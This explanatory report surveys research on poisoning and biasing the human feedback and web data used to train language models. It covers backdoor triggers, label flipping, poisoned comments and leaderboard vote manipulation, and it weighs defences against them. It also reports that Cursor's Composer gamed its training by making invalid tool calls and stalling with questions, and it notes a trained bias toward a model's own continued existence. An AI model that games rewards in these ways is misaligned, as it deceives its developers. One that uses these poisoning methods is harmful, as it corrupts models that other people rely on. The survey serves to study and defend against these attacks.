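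No real people took part in the study, and a booking tool that always fails is artificial, so the experiments can't measure how many users reward harmful answers or how strongly. They do show that a developer can't assume a small group's votes will be averaged away when the model has information about who is voting. Some real users might reward harmful answers on purpose, but the result doesn't depend on that.

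### Evidence from real users

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has since described similar behaviour in Composer, a model it trained on live interactions with users. Composer works by making tool calls, which are requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. Cursor solved this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, which were not penalised.

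Like Williams and colleagues, Cursor had removed bad examples instead of marking them down, which gave the model a way to avoid low scores. But Cursor's fix is easier to apply to a broken tool call, which software can recognise, than to subtle persuasion. When Williams and colleagues counted the filtered conversations as failures, they found no consistent advantage over the other filters.

The largest study of real votes is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and other institutions. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or let the chatbot make a personal decision for them. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million ordinary conversations they examined.

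They then analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up votes than average. Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened. In these, approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's judgement in a way that didn't reflect their own values. Users who had acted this way often expressed regret. This fits the idea that approval falls only once people notice what went wrong.

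We don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Some may have wanted to be told what to do, but we can't tell from a thumbs-up whether a user wanted that or misjudged their own interests.

High user approval of harmful answers also does not necessarily carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers, generated 32 replies to each, and selected among them with a standard Anthropic reward model. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that were harmful. This reward model did not favour harmful replies the way users apparently did, but it did little to reduce them either.

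### Who chooses to vote

Most users never rate an answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, of whom 400 are satisfied and 600 are dissatisfied. If 5% of the satisfied users and 1% of the dissatisfied users vote, the developer receives 20 thumbs-up and six thumbs-down. The votes are 77% positive, although 60% of users are dissatisfied.

A developer who knew the two voting rates could correct the result by dividing each vote count by its rate, which gives 400 (20 ÷ 0.05) and 600 (6 ÷ 0.01). But the developer can't work out those rates from the votes alone. To estimate them, the developer would have to ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, and get answers from people who normally ignore the buttons.

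The bias can also change between model versions. Suppose an updated model flatters people, and the 400 satisfied users now vote 8% of the time, though nobody becomes more or less satisfied. The developer would see the approval rate rise seven points, to 84% (32 of 38 votes), because flattered users vote more often. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error in A/B tests that count votes, since the versions themselves can affect who votes.

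Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated interactions with a moderate or severe risk of harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations may have become riskier, but the people giving feedback may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to complain about them, so personal conversations could make up more of the rated interactions without becoming more common.

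### When a bias travels with quality

Asking a random sample of careful people would remove the bias in who votes, but they could still judge only the answers in front of them. In RLHF, the model being trained usually writes those answers. Suppose a model gives good advice about rice whenever it also recommends a certain rice cooker, and poor advice whenever it doesn't. Careful raters will choose the good advice, so every answer they choose will contain the advertisement. A comparison records which answer won but not the reason, so their votes fit "good advice is better" and "answers with the advertisement are better" equally well.

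Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) named and tested this problem in *Alignment Tampering*, a paper presented at ICML. It arises when some unwanted feature tends to appear in a model's better answers, even if the model has no aim and does not know that it is in training.

The researchers created such a model on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, so that when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. They then followed the usual steps of RLHF. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst.

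In 41.21% of the pairs ranked by GPT-4.1, only the winning answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the losing one did. When people did the ranking, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. But when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings learned the opposite preference, giving the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of such pairs.

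Training on these preferences then made the word much more common:

| Experiment | Answers with the bias before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training with PPO or DPO | 19.4% | 100% |
| Choosing the best of 16 answers | About 20% | About 60% |
| Best of 16, biased answers only slightly better | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Best of 16, model biased with or without "can you" | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Ordinary Qwen3-4B trained with the biased reward model | 10.0% | 21.4% |
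| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B trained with the biased reward model | 11.0% | 15.0% |

The last two rows matter for anyone who reuses a preference dataset. Those models had no link between the word and quality, but they picked up some of the bias from a reward model trained on another model's answers. In a separate test, Hahm and colleagues mixed tainted pairs into an ordinary dataset and found that 5% amplified the bias about as much as fully tainted data did.

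When they repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine other biases, all nine increased. These included sexism, promotion of Tesla and Coca-Cola, and a tendency to favour the model's own continued existence.

To stop the bias, the researchers tried four reward models that had never seen the tainted data. The bias still grew, even though all four preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar. The model's answers were better when they contained the word, so the reward models chose those answers for their quality. When the researchers made the two kinds of answer equally good, the bias stopped growing. The lasting remedy is therefore to get the model to write good answers without the bias, so that raters can choose them.

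Existing methods for making reward models more robust mostly involved a trade-off between reducing bias and improving answers. Two of them held the share of biased answers to 59% and 67%, but the trained models beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. A third produced a model that won more than 90% of comparisons but was biased in every answer. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but the answers improved more slowly.

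Hahm and colleagues also looked for a way to detect the problem. Their method checks whether a model's answers to one prompt fall into two distinct groups, one of which receives higher rewards. It identified "can you" as a common feature of suspicious prompts but had a false positive rate of 56%.

Nobody has yet shown that this happens in normal training without someone setting it up. Milder forms are plausible, since good answers often share features unrelated to their quality, and even a slight advantage was enough in the experiments. A developer can test a reward model for bias toward a particular feature by having it score pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. The researchers found the preference for "AI" this way, but the test finds only biases that someone has thought to look for.

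## How much dishonest feedback does it take to change a model?

In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*. Users soon got it to post racist messages and deny the Holocaust. Microsoft took the chatbot offline within 24 hours and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to BBC's *Tay*. But users could also tell Tay to repeat what they had said, according to Neowin, so some of the worst posts involved no learning.

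Researchers have since trained models on data with a known number of false examples to see how many it takes to change a model. The number depends heavily on what the attacker controls. Someone who adds to a public dataset can write the prompt, both answers and the verdict on which is better. A paid rater usually controls only the verdict. A chatbot user can choose the prompt and vote, but the model writes the answer.

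### Writing whole examples

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker, such as a marketing team, who wants chatbots to praise a product or criticise a rival's. The attacker adds comparisons to a public dataset and hopes a developer will train on it. The researchers tested this with six subjects, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They added 3,500 comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to one of 44,000 (4.6%), then trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters and a language model with 11 billion.

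In the smaller dataset, a reward model trained on clean data scored the planted kind of answer above the genuine favourite 22% of the time, compared with 88% for one trained on the poisoned data. In the larger dataset, the clean reward model already did so 65% of the time, and poisoning raised this to 90%. In most of the experiments, one round of best-of-N training then roughly doubled how often the language model gave such answers.

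This study followed the main stages of RLHF, but with small models that are now several years old. The threat is greatest for developers who rely on public datasets, because outsiders have fewer chances to add examples when a company collects its own comparisons.

For PoisonBench, Fu and colleagues tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the user's message contains a trigger phrase. In one attack, they altered 3% of the comparisons so that the winning answer mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration.

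The trigger raised the average rate of mentions across the four subjects by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Without the trigger, most of the models behaved almost as if they had trained on clean data, so a developer running ordinary tests would probably have noticed nothing.

Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average effect was 8 points for the smallest model, 31 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 78 for 14 billion and 54 for 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, it fell from 2.3 points to 0.7 as size increased. The effect also varied within a single model. The trigger made Llama-2-7B mention Trump 96 points more often but Tesla only 4 points more often, so a developer who had tested only Tesla would have thought the model fairly safe.

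A second attack altered 5% of the comparisons in another dataset to make triggered answers worse. It damaged helpfulness and the ability to follow instructions much more than truthfulness or honesty. Another test used statements of the current year as triggers. Models trained on poisoned examples labelled 2024 and 2025 also gave less helpful answers for 2026 and 2027, although neither year had appeared in training. Searching the data for a suspicious phrase would therefore not reveal every trigger.

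To measure the effect of the amount, Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%. They found a log-linear relationship, meaning that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rises in a roughly straight line with the share. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the line was:

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

Here f is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla and r is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. Each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies f by about 4.2.

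| Poisoned share | Answers mentioning Tesla, according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model's behaviour substantially. For this model, though, the formula gives almost no change when 0.1% of the data is poisoned and a very steep rise between 3% and 5%. The formula is also only a rough guide. For Qwen-1.5-14B, the corresponding formula gives about 6% when 3% of the data is poisoned, whereas the main experiment found an increase of 65 points.

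Learning a false preference also doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the training comparisons favoured answers that were negative about AI. After DPO, the preference for such answers carried over only partly to prompts the models had not seen in training.

PoisonBench used a single preference dataset and a single training method for each model, and in that respect it is further from commercial practice than Best-of-Venom. Large developers combine many sources and several reward signals, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and the other signals might or might not weaken an attack.

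### Changing only the verdict

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, studied an attacker who works as a rater and can only pick the wrong winner. They flipped 5% of the verdicts in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, choosing ones that would teach a model to write longer answers. After DPO, models with 3.8, 7 and 13 billion parameters wrote answers on average 55%, 108% and 163% longer than those of models trained on the original verdicts.

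They also worked out how an attacker could use fewer flips. The reward model in their analysis represents each answer as a few thousand numbers. If there are many more comparisons than numbers, different sets of false verdicts can produce the same reward model, and the attacker can look for the smallest set. A larger dataset gives the attacker more sets to choose from. This method reduced the number of flips by 20 to 30%, but answers then grew by only 27 to 127%. In a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, it did not reduce the number of flips.

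Real raters are in a weaker position than the attacker assumed in the theory, who can see the whole dataset and knows how the reward model represents answers. A rater normally sees only the tasks they receive. Five per cent of the 160,800 verdicts is about 8,000, which would take one person a long time to give, though a dishonest labelling platform could alter that many.

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made three models with 7 billion parameters give harmful answers by altering 0.5% of the training data, or about 212 of 42,537 comparisons. In an earlier study of RLHF with PPO, Rando and Tramèr needed to alter about 4%. The two attacks chose their examples differently, so the eightfold difference may not be due entirely to DPO.

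Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a model on clean data and used it to find the comparisons that would have the most influence if reversed. They also added a trigger to the prompts, which a rater who controls only the verdict cannot do. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, for Llama 2 7B's answers to prompts containing the trigger.

| Comparisons altered | After two passes through the data | After five passes |
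|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, chosen at random | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 0.5%, chosen for influence | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 4%, chosen at random | 2.45 | 3.43 |

When examples were chosen at random, poisoning DPO took about as much bad data as poisoning PPO had. DPO is particularly vulnerable to attackers who choose carefully which examples to poison, whereas Rando and Tramèr found that choosing examples by the gap in reward did not help against PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's separate reward model makes it more robust. Even against DPO, careful selection made hardly any difference after two passes through the training data, so a developer who trains more briefly may be safer.

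To select comparisons well, the attacker also needs knowledge of the particular model. The most influential comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, though Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of theirs. Without a trigger, the attacker had to alter about 25% of the data even with careful selection, an amount the researchers call impractical.

That 25% is higher than the 5% that was enough to lengthen answers because the attackers wanted different things. Many honest raters already prefer long answers, so the data partly support an attacker who wants more length. To make a model harmful in every conversation, an attacker has to overcome most of the honest verdicts.

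Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, gave a mathematical reason why some goals cost more than others. They studied a simplified form of DPO in which the model can only adjust the weights of a fixed list of features. Suppose training has somehow brought the model to the attacker's goal. The honest data would then pull it back with a certain total strength, g. One false verdict can cancel at most 2k of that pull, where k is the constant in the DPO formula, so the attacker needs at least

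g / 2k

false verdicts. Some goals are out of reach however many verdicts the attacker flips, because a rater can only choose between the answers on offer. Finding the best verdicts to flip is also a hard computational problem in general, although shortcuts can work well. These results hold exactly only for the simplified model, since in a full language model the effect of a flip changes as training goes on.

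### Voting on a chatbot's own answers

A chatbot user has less control over the data than someone who writes whole examples, but anyone can become a user. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether a user could change what a model tells everyone else. Their attacker words questions so that the model sometimes gives a false answer, then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the true ones. If the provider later trains on these votes, every user gets the altered model.

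The researchers simulated this with two open models, each with 7 billion parameters, and report their main results for one of them, Zephyr. They mixed 200 malicious votes with 1,800 ordinary examples and trained on the mix using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. They then tested for the false content with both two-option and open-ended questions.

| False content | Chosen before the attack | Chosen after the attack | Given in open answers after the attack |
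|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | No effect at this amount |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | No effect at this amount |
| Insecure program code | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

The results for open questions matter most, because people rarely give a chatbot two options to choose from. On these questions, the attack taught the model a bad coding habit but not a false fact. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it has learned. With 5,000 malicious votes in a dataset of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of open answers.

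When the researchers placed approved false answers directly in the training data, at the same proportion of 10%, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open answers. Most of that effect disappeared when the attacker had to work through the model's own replies.

The training method also mattered. With DPO, Hillel and colleagues report 11% for the choice between two options and 5% for open answers. These results are far weaker than their others, though they call them comparable. Their broadest claim, that a single ordinary user can cause lasting changes for everyone, is well supported for insecure code but much less so for facts.

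Commercial companies do train on users' votes, as the GPT-4o update showed, so that part of the attack is realistic. The rest of the set-up is less so. The researchers built the conversation logs themselves and did not filter out odd-looking prompts, as a provider easily could. One person also could not supply 10% of the feedback for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

The number of malicious votes may matter more than their share, however. Hillel and colleagues reached this conclusion, as other researchers have for poisoned web pages in pretraining. In the test with false financial news, 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary examples still led the model to choose the false option 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack.

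### Why the overall share misleads

If 500 of the 100,000 comparisons in a dataset are false, they make up 0.5% of the data. If honest raters prefer answer A 90% of the time and the false verdicts are spread evenly over the dataset, A's share falls by less than half a percentage point.

Suppose that all 500 false verdicts concern one medicine, about which there are only 600 honest comparisons. Of these, 540 favour answer A, which describes the medicine's side effects accurately, and 60 favour answer B, which leaves them out. Adding the 500 false verdicts for B leaves A with 540 votes out of 1,100, or 49%. The attacker has reversed the majority on this topic with half a per cent of the data.

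If there are h honest comparisons on a topic and a share p of them favours A, the attacker needs more than

(2p − 1) × h

false ones to put B ahead. Here that is 0.8 × 600, or 480. Adding a million comparisons about cookery would leave the number at 480, but adding 5,400 honest comparisons about the medicine would raise it to 4,800.

This helps to explain two results that seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset grows in proportion to the dataset's size. Hillel and colleagues found that enlarging the dataset hardly protected the model. But they added general feedback, and they suggest that most of it was unrelated to the false news and so could not cancel it. If the honest data on the attacker's topic had grown as well, the attacker would probably have needed more votes.

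The calculation is a simplification, because a reward model doesn't keep a separate count for each topic. Training on other medicines may shift it back towards A, or the false verdicts may make it give less weight to side effects in general. Still, the risk is greatest on narrow topics that few honest raters see, including many on which someone has a product to sell.

### Votes that rank models

On LMArena, a public website, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models whose names are hidden and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model and ranks the models by score. As Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking*, a high rank brings a company publicity, customers and funding. The company, its fans and its investors therefore have a reason to vote dishonestly.

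In 2025, Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues studied attackers who identify their favoured model's answer and vote for it. That same year, Min and colleagues showed that an attacker can also use contests in which that model does not appear, because a defeat for a close rival lowers the rival's score. In 2026, Fleisig and colleagues compared this kind of voting with two other methods, using a public set of more than 100,000 real LMArena votes on 55 models. They added up to 10,000 artificial votes, or up to ten copies of existing models, and recalculated the ranking.

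| Method | What the attacker does | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Votes for the favoured model and against its rivals | 20 places |
| Strategic prompting | Asks only the kind of question that the model handles well | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Enters copies of a model that makes the favoured one look good | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Does both | 45 places |

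The combined figure is an extreme case, as only nine models rose by more than ten places.

Strategic prompting is hard for the site to detect because every vote can be sincere. The model Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place when the added contests were all in Hungarian, a language in which it did well compared with the others. Checking whether voters had picked the better answer would have found nothing wrong, because the false impression came from the choice of questions.

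Strategic nomination works because a model's score depends on which other models it is compared with. Suppose voters prefer B to A 60% of the time, so B ranks higher. Someone then enters a weak model, C, which loses to A 90% of the time but to B only 60% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks the models by their average share of wins. A now averages 65% (40% against B and 90% against C) and B averages 60%, so A ranks above B even though voters still prefer B in direct comparisons.

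Fleisig and colleagues did not try any of this on the live site, for ethical reasons. They found that moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes, or under 2% of the total, and that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the votes already cast. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so the same rise might take up to 100,000 there. Its coding and search rankings are closer in size to the study's dataset and would be easier to manipulate.

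LMArena tries to detect bots and removes answers in which a model gives its own name, but Fleisig and colleagues could still identify open models from their answers with a precision of over 80%, and did better than chance with commercial ones. They suggest requiring voters to log in and looking for people whose votes always help the same model, since an honest voter's choices should help and hurt it about equally. An attacker could avoid this check by mixing in honest votes or dividing the work among many accounts.

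They also tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. It cut the largest rise due to strategic nomination from 15 places to eight, but the average possible rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. They suggest countering strategic prompting by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. This would limit the effect of a flood of questions in Hungarian, but an attacker could choose a category that the site does not track.

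Another dispute concerns LMArena's own rules. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues argued that the site favoured some companies by letting them test models privately before release, sampling models unevenly and quietly removing some. LMArena published a response, and Fleisig and colleagues say the extent of these problems is debated. Such practices could distort the ranking even if every voter were honest.

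False votes can also reach models directly. LMArena's 100,000 votes are licensed for reuse, so a developer could train a reward model on them. A vote cast to damage a rival would then become a false preference comparison. Sincere votes on strategically chosen prompts would do less harm to the reward model's judgement, but they would fill the data with one kind of question. Reddit's votes have already become training data. Stanford Human Preferences, the larger dataset in Best-of-Venom, consists of comparisons that researchers extracted from Reddit's upvotes and downvotes.

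### Defences and what they missed

An obvious defence is to look for examples that seem unusual and remove them. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several methods that had worked for image classifiers:

- **Internal representations.** In image classifiers, poisoned examples often stand apart from clean ones in the model's internal representation. In the language models they did not, even when the poison made up 5% of the data.
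- **Effects on training.** The researchers grouped examples by how they changed the model. The groups that consisted mainly of poisoned examples had only one to five members each, so removing them would hardly have helped.
- **Poor fit.** They removed the 10% of examples that the model fitted worst. This missed most of the poison.
- **Good fit.** Removing the examples that the model fitted best caught about 60% of those chosen for influence, but it was ineffective against poison chosen at random.

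Baumgärtner and colleagues also found that detection failed, because their planted answers closely resembled the genuine ones. Training the language model and the reward model on separate datasets weakened the attack but did not prevent it. In ordinary RLHF, a single poisoned dataset can lead the language model to write the planted answers and the reward model to score them higher. Separating the datasets requires a second source of good data.

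Training methods designed for noisy labels may not help much against poisoned feedback. When Fu and colleagues tested one such variant of DPO on Llama-2-7B, poisoning lowered the quality of triggered answers by an average of 28.6 points, compared with 30.0 for ordinary DPO. The drop was 22.7 points with another variant, IPO, possibly because it is less prone to overfitting. Methods for noisy labels mainly address random mistakes, whereas an attacker's errors all favor the same behavior.

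*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a defence that removes, or gives less weight to, the comparisons whose reversal would most affect training, without trying to determine whether anyone has tampered with them. The researchers tested it on a simplified model with 384 features, after flipping 30% of 160,000 verdicts. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice.

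The defence worked very well when the attacker had flipped the most influential verdicts. The model's choices differed from those of a model trained on honest data by 0.155 with ordinary DPO and by 0.018 with the defence, where zero means no difference. This is close to a best case, because the defence removed the same comparisons that the attacker had chosen. The benefit was much smaller against an attacker with a specific goal, who flipped a different set. In that test, training with and without the defence both included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and removing influential comparisons lowered the difference only from 0.130 to 0.118.

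The defence also discards honest comparisons. In tests on three datasets, it helped when 20 to 30% of the verdicts were false, but when fewer were false, losing honest comparisons could do more harm than the attack. The developer must also set the maximum number of false verdicts the defence assumes. If that number is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence removes more honest comparisons than necessary.

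All these methods examine the dataset as a whole or each example separately. In the medicine example, a developer could learn more by checking how many people supplied the comparisons on that topic, and how the result would change without the most active contributors. If five accounts had provided 500 of the 1,100 comparisons, leaving them out would restore A's share to 90%. If those 500 comparisons had instead come from 500 accounts that each voted once, the developer would first have to work out whether the accounts belonged to different people.

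## How reliable are open websites as training sources?

Developers who collect votes can count the accounts behind them, but they often can't do this for web text. When someone comments on a news article or edits a wiki, a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) saves the page, and the text may end up in a pretraining set with billions of others. Developers filter web pages heavily before training, but the filters mostly assess style and format, so a well-written false claim can pass as easily as a true one.

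### From a comment to a training set

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb, two open pretraining datasets. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much false text could get from comment sections into such a dataset. To avoid tampering with real sites, they used saved copies of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl. They replaced readers' comments with their own and applied the filters used for Dolma 3.

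| Step | What stops a false comment | What lets it through | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting | Sites without comments; moderators | Open comment sections | 3.4% of pages had comments |
| Text extraction | Software that strips menus and other clutter | Comments look like ordinary page text | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters | Blocked addresses; limits on length and repetition | A comment on an otherwise normal page | 28.8% |
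| Language filter | Pages that don't look English | Fluent English | 40.4% |
| Quality filter | Pages that score too low for their topic | Good writing, true or false | 47.1% |
| Deduplication | Copies of whole pages | The same comment under different articles | All |

Multiplying these shares gives about 0.13%. If someone commented on every page that had comments, that share of crawled pages would reach the final collection with a planted comment. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents, so Graf and colleagues conclude that comments could affect more of the data than Wikipedia does.

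But 0.13% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The researchers did not test whether moderators or spam filters on live sites would have removed the comments. In a larger sample, only 23% of the pages with comment software let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would cut the estimate to about 0.03%.

The filters score a page as a whole, so a comment can pass because the article above it is good. One test comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and its page scored almost 300 times the minimum for its topic. Adverts rarely get into the data. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in the crawl, because adverts load after the crawler has saved the page.

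Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. When Graf and colleagues tried this, random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents, but false claims in ordinary language survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore protects well against planted gibberish but poorly against propaganda.

Deduplication can also miss repetition over time. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million articles from state-run or state-funded media in FineWeb and its multilingual version. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online for years can enter the training data many times. Removing duplicates between crawls as well would have left 58 million articles.

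Wikipedia's editors remove many false edits, but a training set contains a copy from a single moment. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could predict to the minute when Wikipedia's official snapshot would reach an article. A false edit made just before then would stay in the copy even after volunteers reverted it, much as deleted parks could remain in Niantic's copy of OpenStreetMap. The paper also examined datasets that developers distribute as lists of links. If a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put new content at the old address.

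### Why 250 documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. In this joint study, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text.

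The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on models of every size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the number of attack examples also mattered more than their share of the data, even as clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

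Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The choice of trigger probably matters too because, as with the false verdicts about one medicine, only honest data on the attacker's topic counteracts the attack. A made-up trigger phrase hardly ever appears in honest text, so enlarging the dataset adds almost nothing that contradicts the poisoned documents. But a great many accurate pages would contradict a lie about a famous vaccine, so 250 documents might do very little.

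The study tested a narrow and fairly harmless behaviour and did not examine whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. In a related test, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this response. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting pages into the training set, since someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

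Graf and colleagues combine the two results. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data, which automated software could do. However, 250 is not a known threshold for comments. The 250 documents in the earlier study averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much planted text.

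### What remains after later training

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted statements that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then tested each model on pairs of sentences that differed only in which name came first, and checked which sentence it assigned a higher probability. The table shows how often their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, gave the higher probability to the sentence that matched the planted view.

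| Planted share of the training text | After pretraining | After training as a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Pretraining clearly instilled the bias, even at the lowest dose. After training on ordinary chat and safety examples, two or three percentage points of it remained. The test used 20 sentence pairs for each of three rivalries, so that is only one or two pairs in 60.

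These statements were formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Statements in plain prose are harder to catch, but in the largest model their effect disappeared after the chatbot training. Smaller models kept more of the bias, with the smallest retaining about 40% and the two largest less than 15%. This is mildly reassuring for commercial models, though they are far bigger and their developers train them differently.

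*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend for a hidden trigger, which survived later training on clean data more often in larger models. The two results may be compatible. Chatbot training includes many questions that call for balanced answers, but a developer who doesn't know about a trigger is unlikely to include examples that correct it.

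A model can also lose a false detail but keep the story around it. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on unrelated text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

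Models trained on the false posts mentioned arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three for models trained on the corrected posts and one for models trained on unrelated text. Most of the 15 were answers to prompts that did not mention arson. The models still described arrests even when they no longer gave the inflated number, so testing only for the number could have missed the problem.

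The false posts made up 1.76% of the text in this extra training, a far higher proportion than one rumour would reach in a web crawl. The experiment shows what kind of falsehood can persist, but not how often this happens. Some people who shared the arson story probably believed it, but training on their posts would have had the same effect as training on posts from a deliberate campaign.

### Learned in training or looked up when asked

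Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system finds pages that match the question, adds them to the prompt and instructs the model to answer from them. The model doesn't change during this process, so a false page can affect a chatbot's answers without being in its training data.

News reports often confuse training on a web page with looking it up. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, based on a contest he had invented. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, the chatbots had almost certainly looked the page up, because developers do not collect, filter and train on new pages that quickly.

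If a chatbot looked the claim up, deleting the page should eventually correct the answer, but if the model learned the claim in training, it will probably keep it until the developer trains it again. Look-up is also much easier to influence. One page can determine the answer to an obscure question if no other page discusses it, whereas in pretraining that page is one among billions. Asking the same question with web search switched off is a simple way to tell whether the model learned the claim or looked it up, although it may also guess.

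### Promotion on Reddit

Companies have long tried to rank highly in search results, and some now pay marketers to get their products into chatbots' answers. Reddit is an obvious place to do this. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) cites an industry analysis of over four billion citations in which Reddit was the most cited site across three AI search services.

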